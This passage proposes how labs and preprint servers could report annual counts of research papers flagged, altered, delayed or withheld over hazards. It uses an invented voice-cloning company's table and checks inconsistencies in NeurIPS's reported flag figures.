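A useful annual record could be short, with the number of papers reviewed and the number flagged, altered, delayed, restricted and withheld, and the reason in each case. Here is an invented year at the voice-cloning company, which reviewed 300 papers and flagged 40. A paper that reviewers both altered and delayed appears in both rows.

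| Outcome | Possible misuse | Speeding up AI | Law or trade secrets | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Delayed | 2, for three months each | 1, for six months | 4, for one month each | 0 |
| Restricted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Withheld | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The company withheld seven papers, or 2.3 percent, but only one of them, or 0.3 percent, over possible misuse. If it reported only the total, readers might think it had found a great deal of dangerous research. Preprint servers would also need to count refusals over hazards separately. According to *The Story behind the Science*, bioRxiv and medRxiv also receive a fair amount of pseudoscience, so readers would learn little about hazards from a single total of refusals.

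The record should also show how many authors withdrew a paper after it was flagged and how many papers were still awaiting a decision at the end of the year. Otherwise, a laboratory could report a refusal rate of zero by leaving papers undecided.

Everyone would need to count flagged papers at the same stage for the figures to be comparable. NeurIPS reported 500 flagged papers for 2022 in that year's retrospective but 474 in the 2023 retrospective, which labels its figures preliminary. Publishing counts as well as percentages would also help readers check the figures. The 2023 retrospective lists 76 papers flagged for inappropriate applications as 21.0 percent of main-track flags, but 76 of that year's 395 main-track flags is 19.2 percent. Dividing 76 by 362, the previous year's main-track total, gives 21.0 percent.

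When a laboratory withholds only a few papers, publishing the number can help outsiders identify them. If a laboratory with six biologists reported that it had withheld one biology paper, a colleague elsewhere might guess which one. To reduce this risk, the laboratory could publish combined figures for three years or give only broad reasons, such as "possible misuse", and share the details with an outside auditor.
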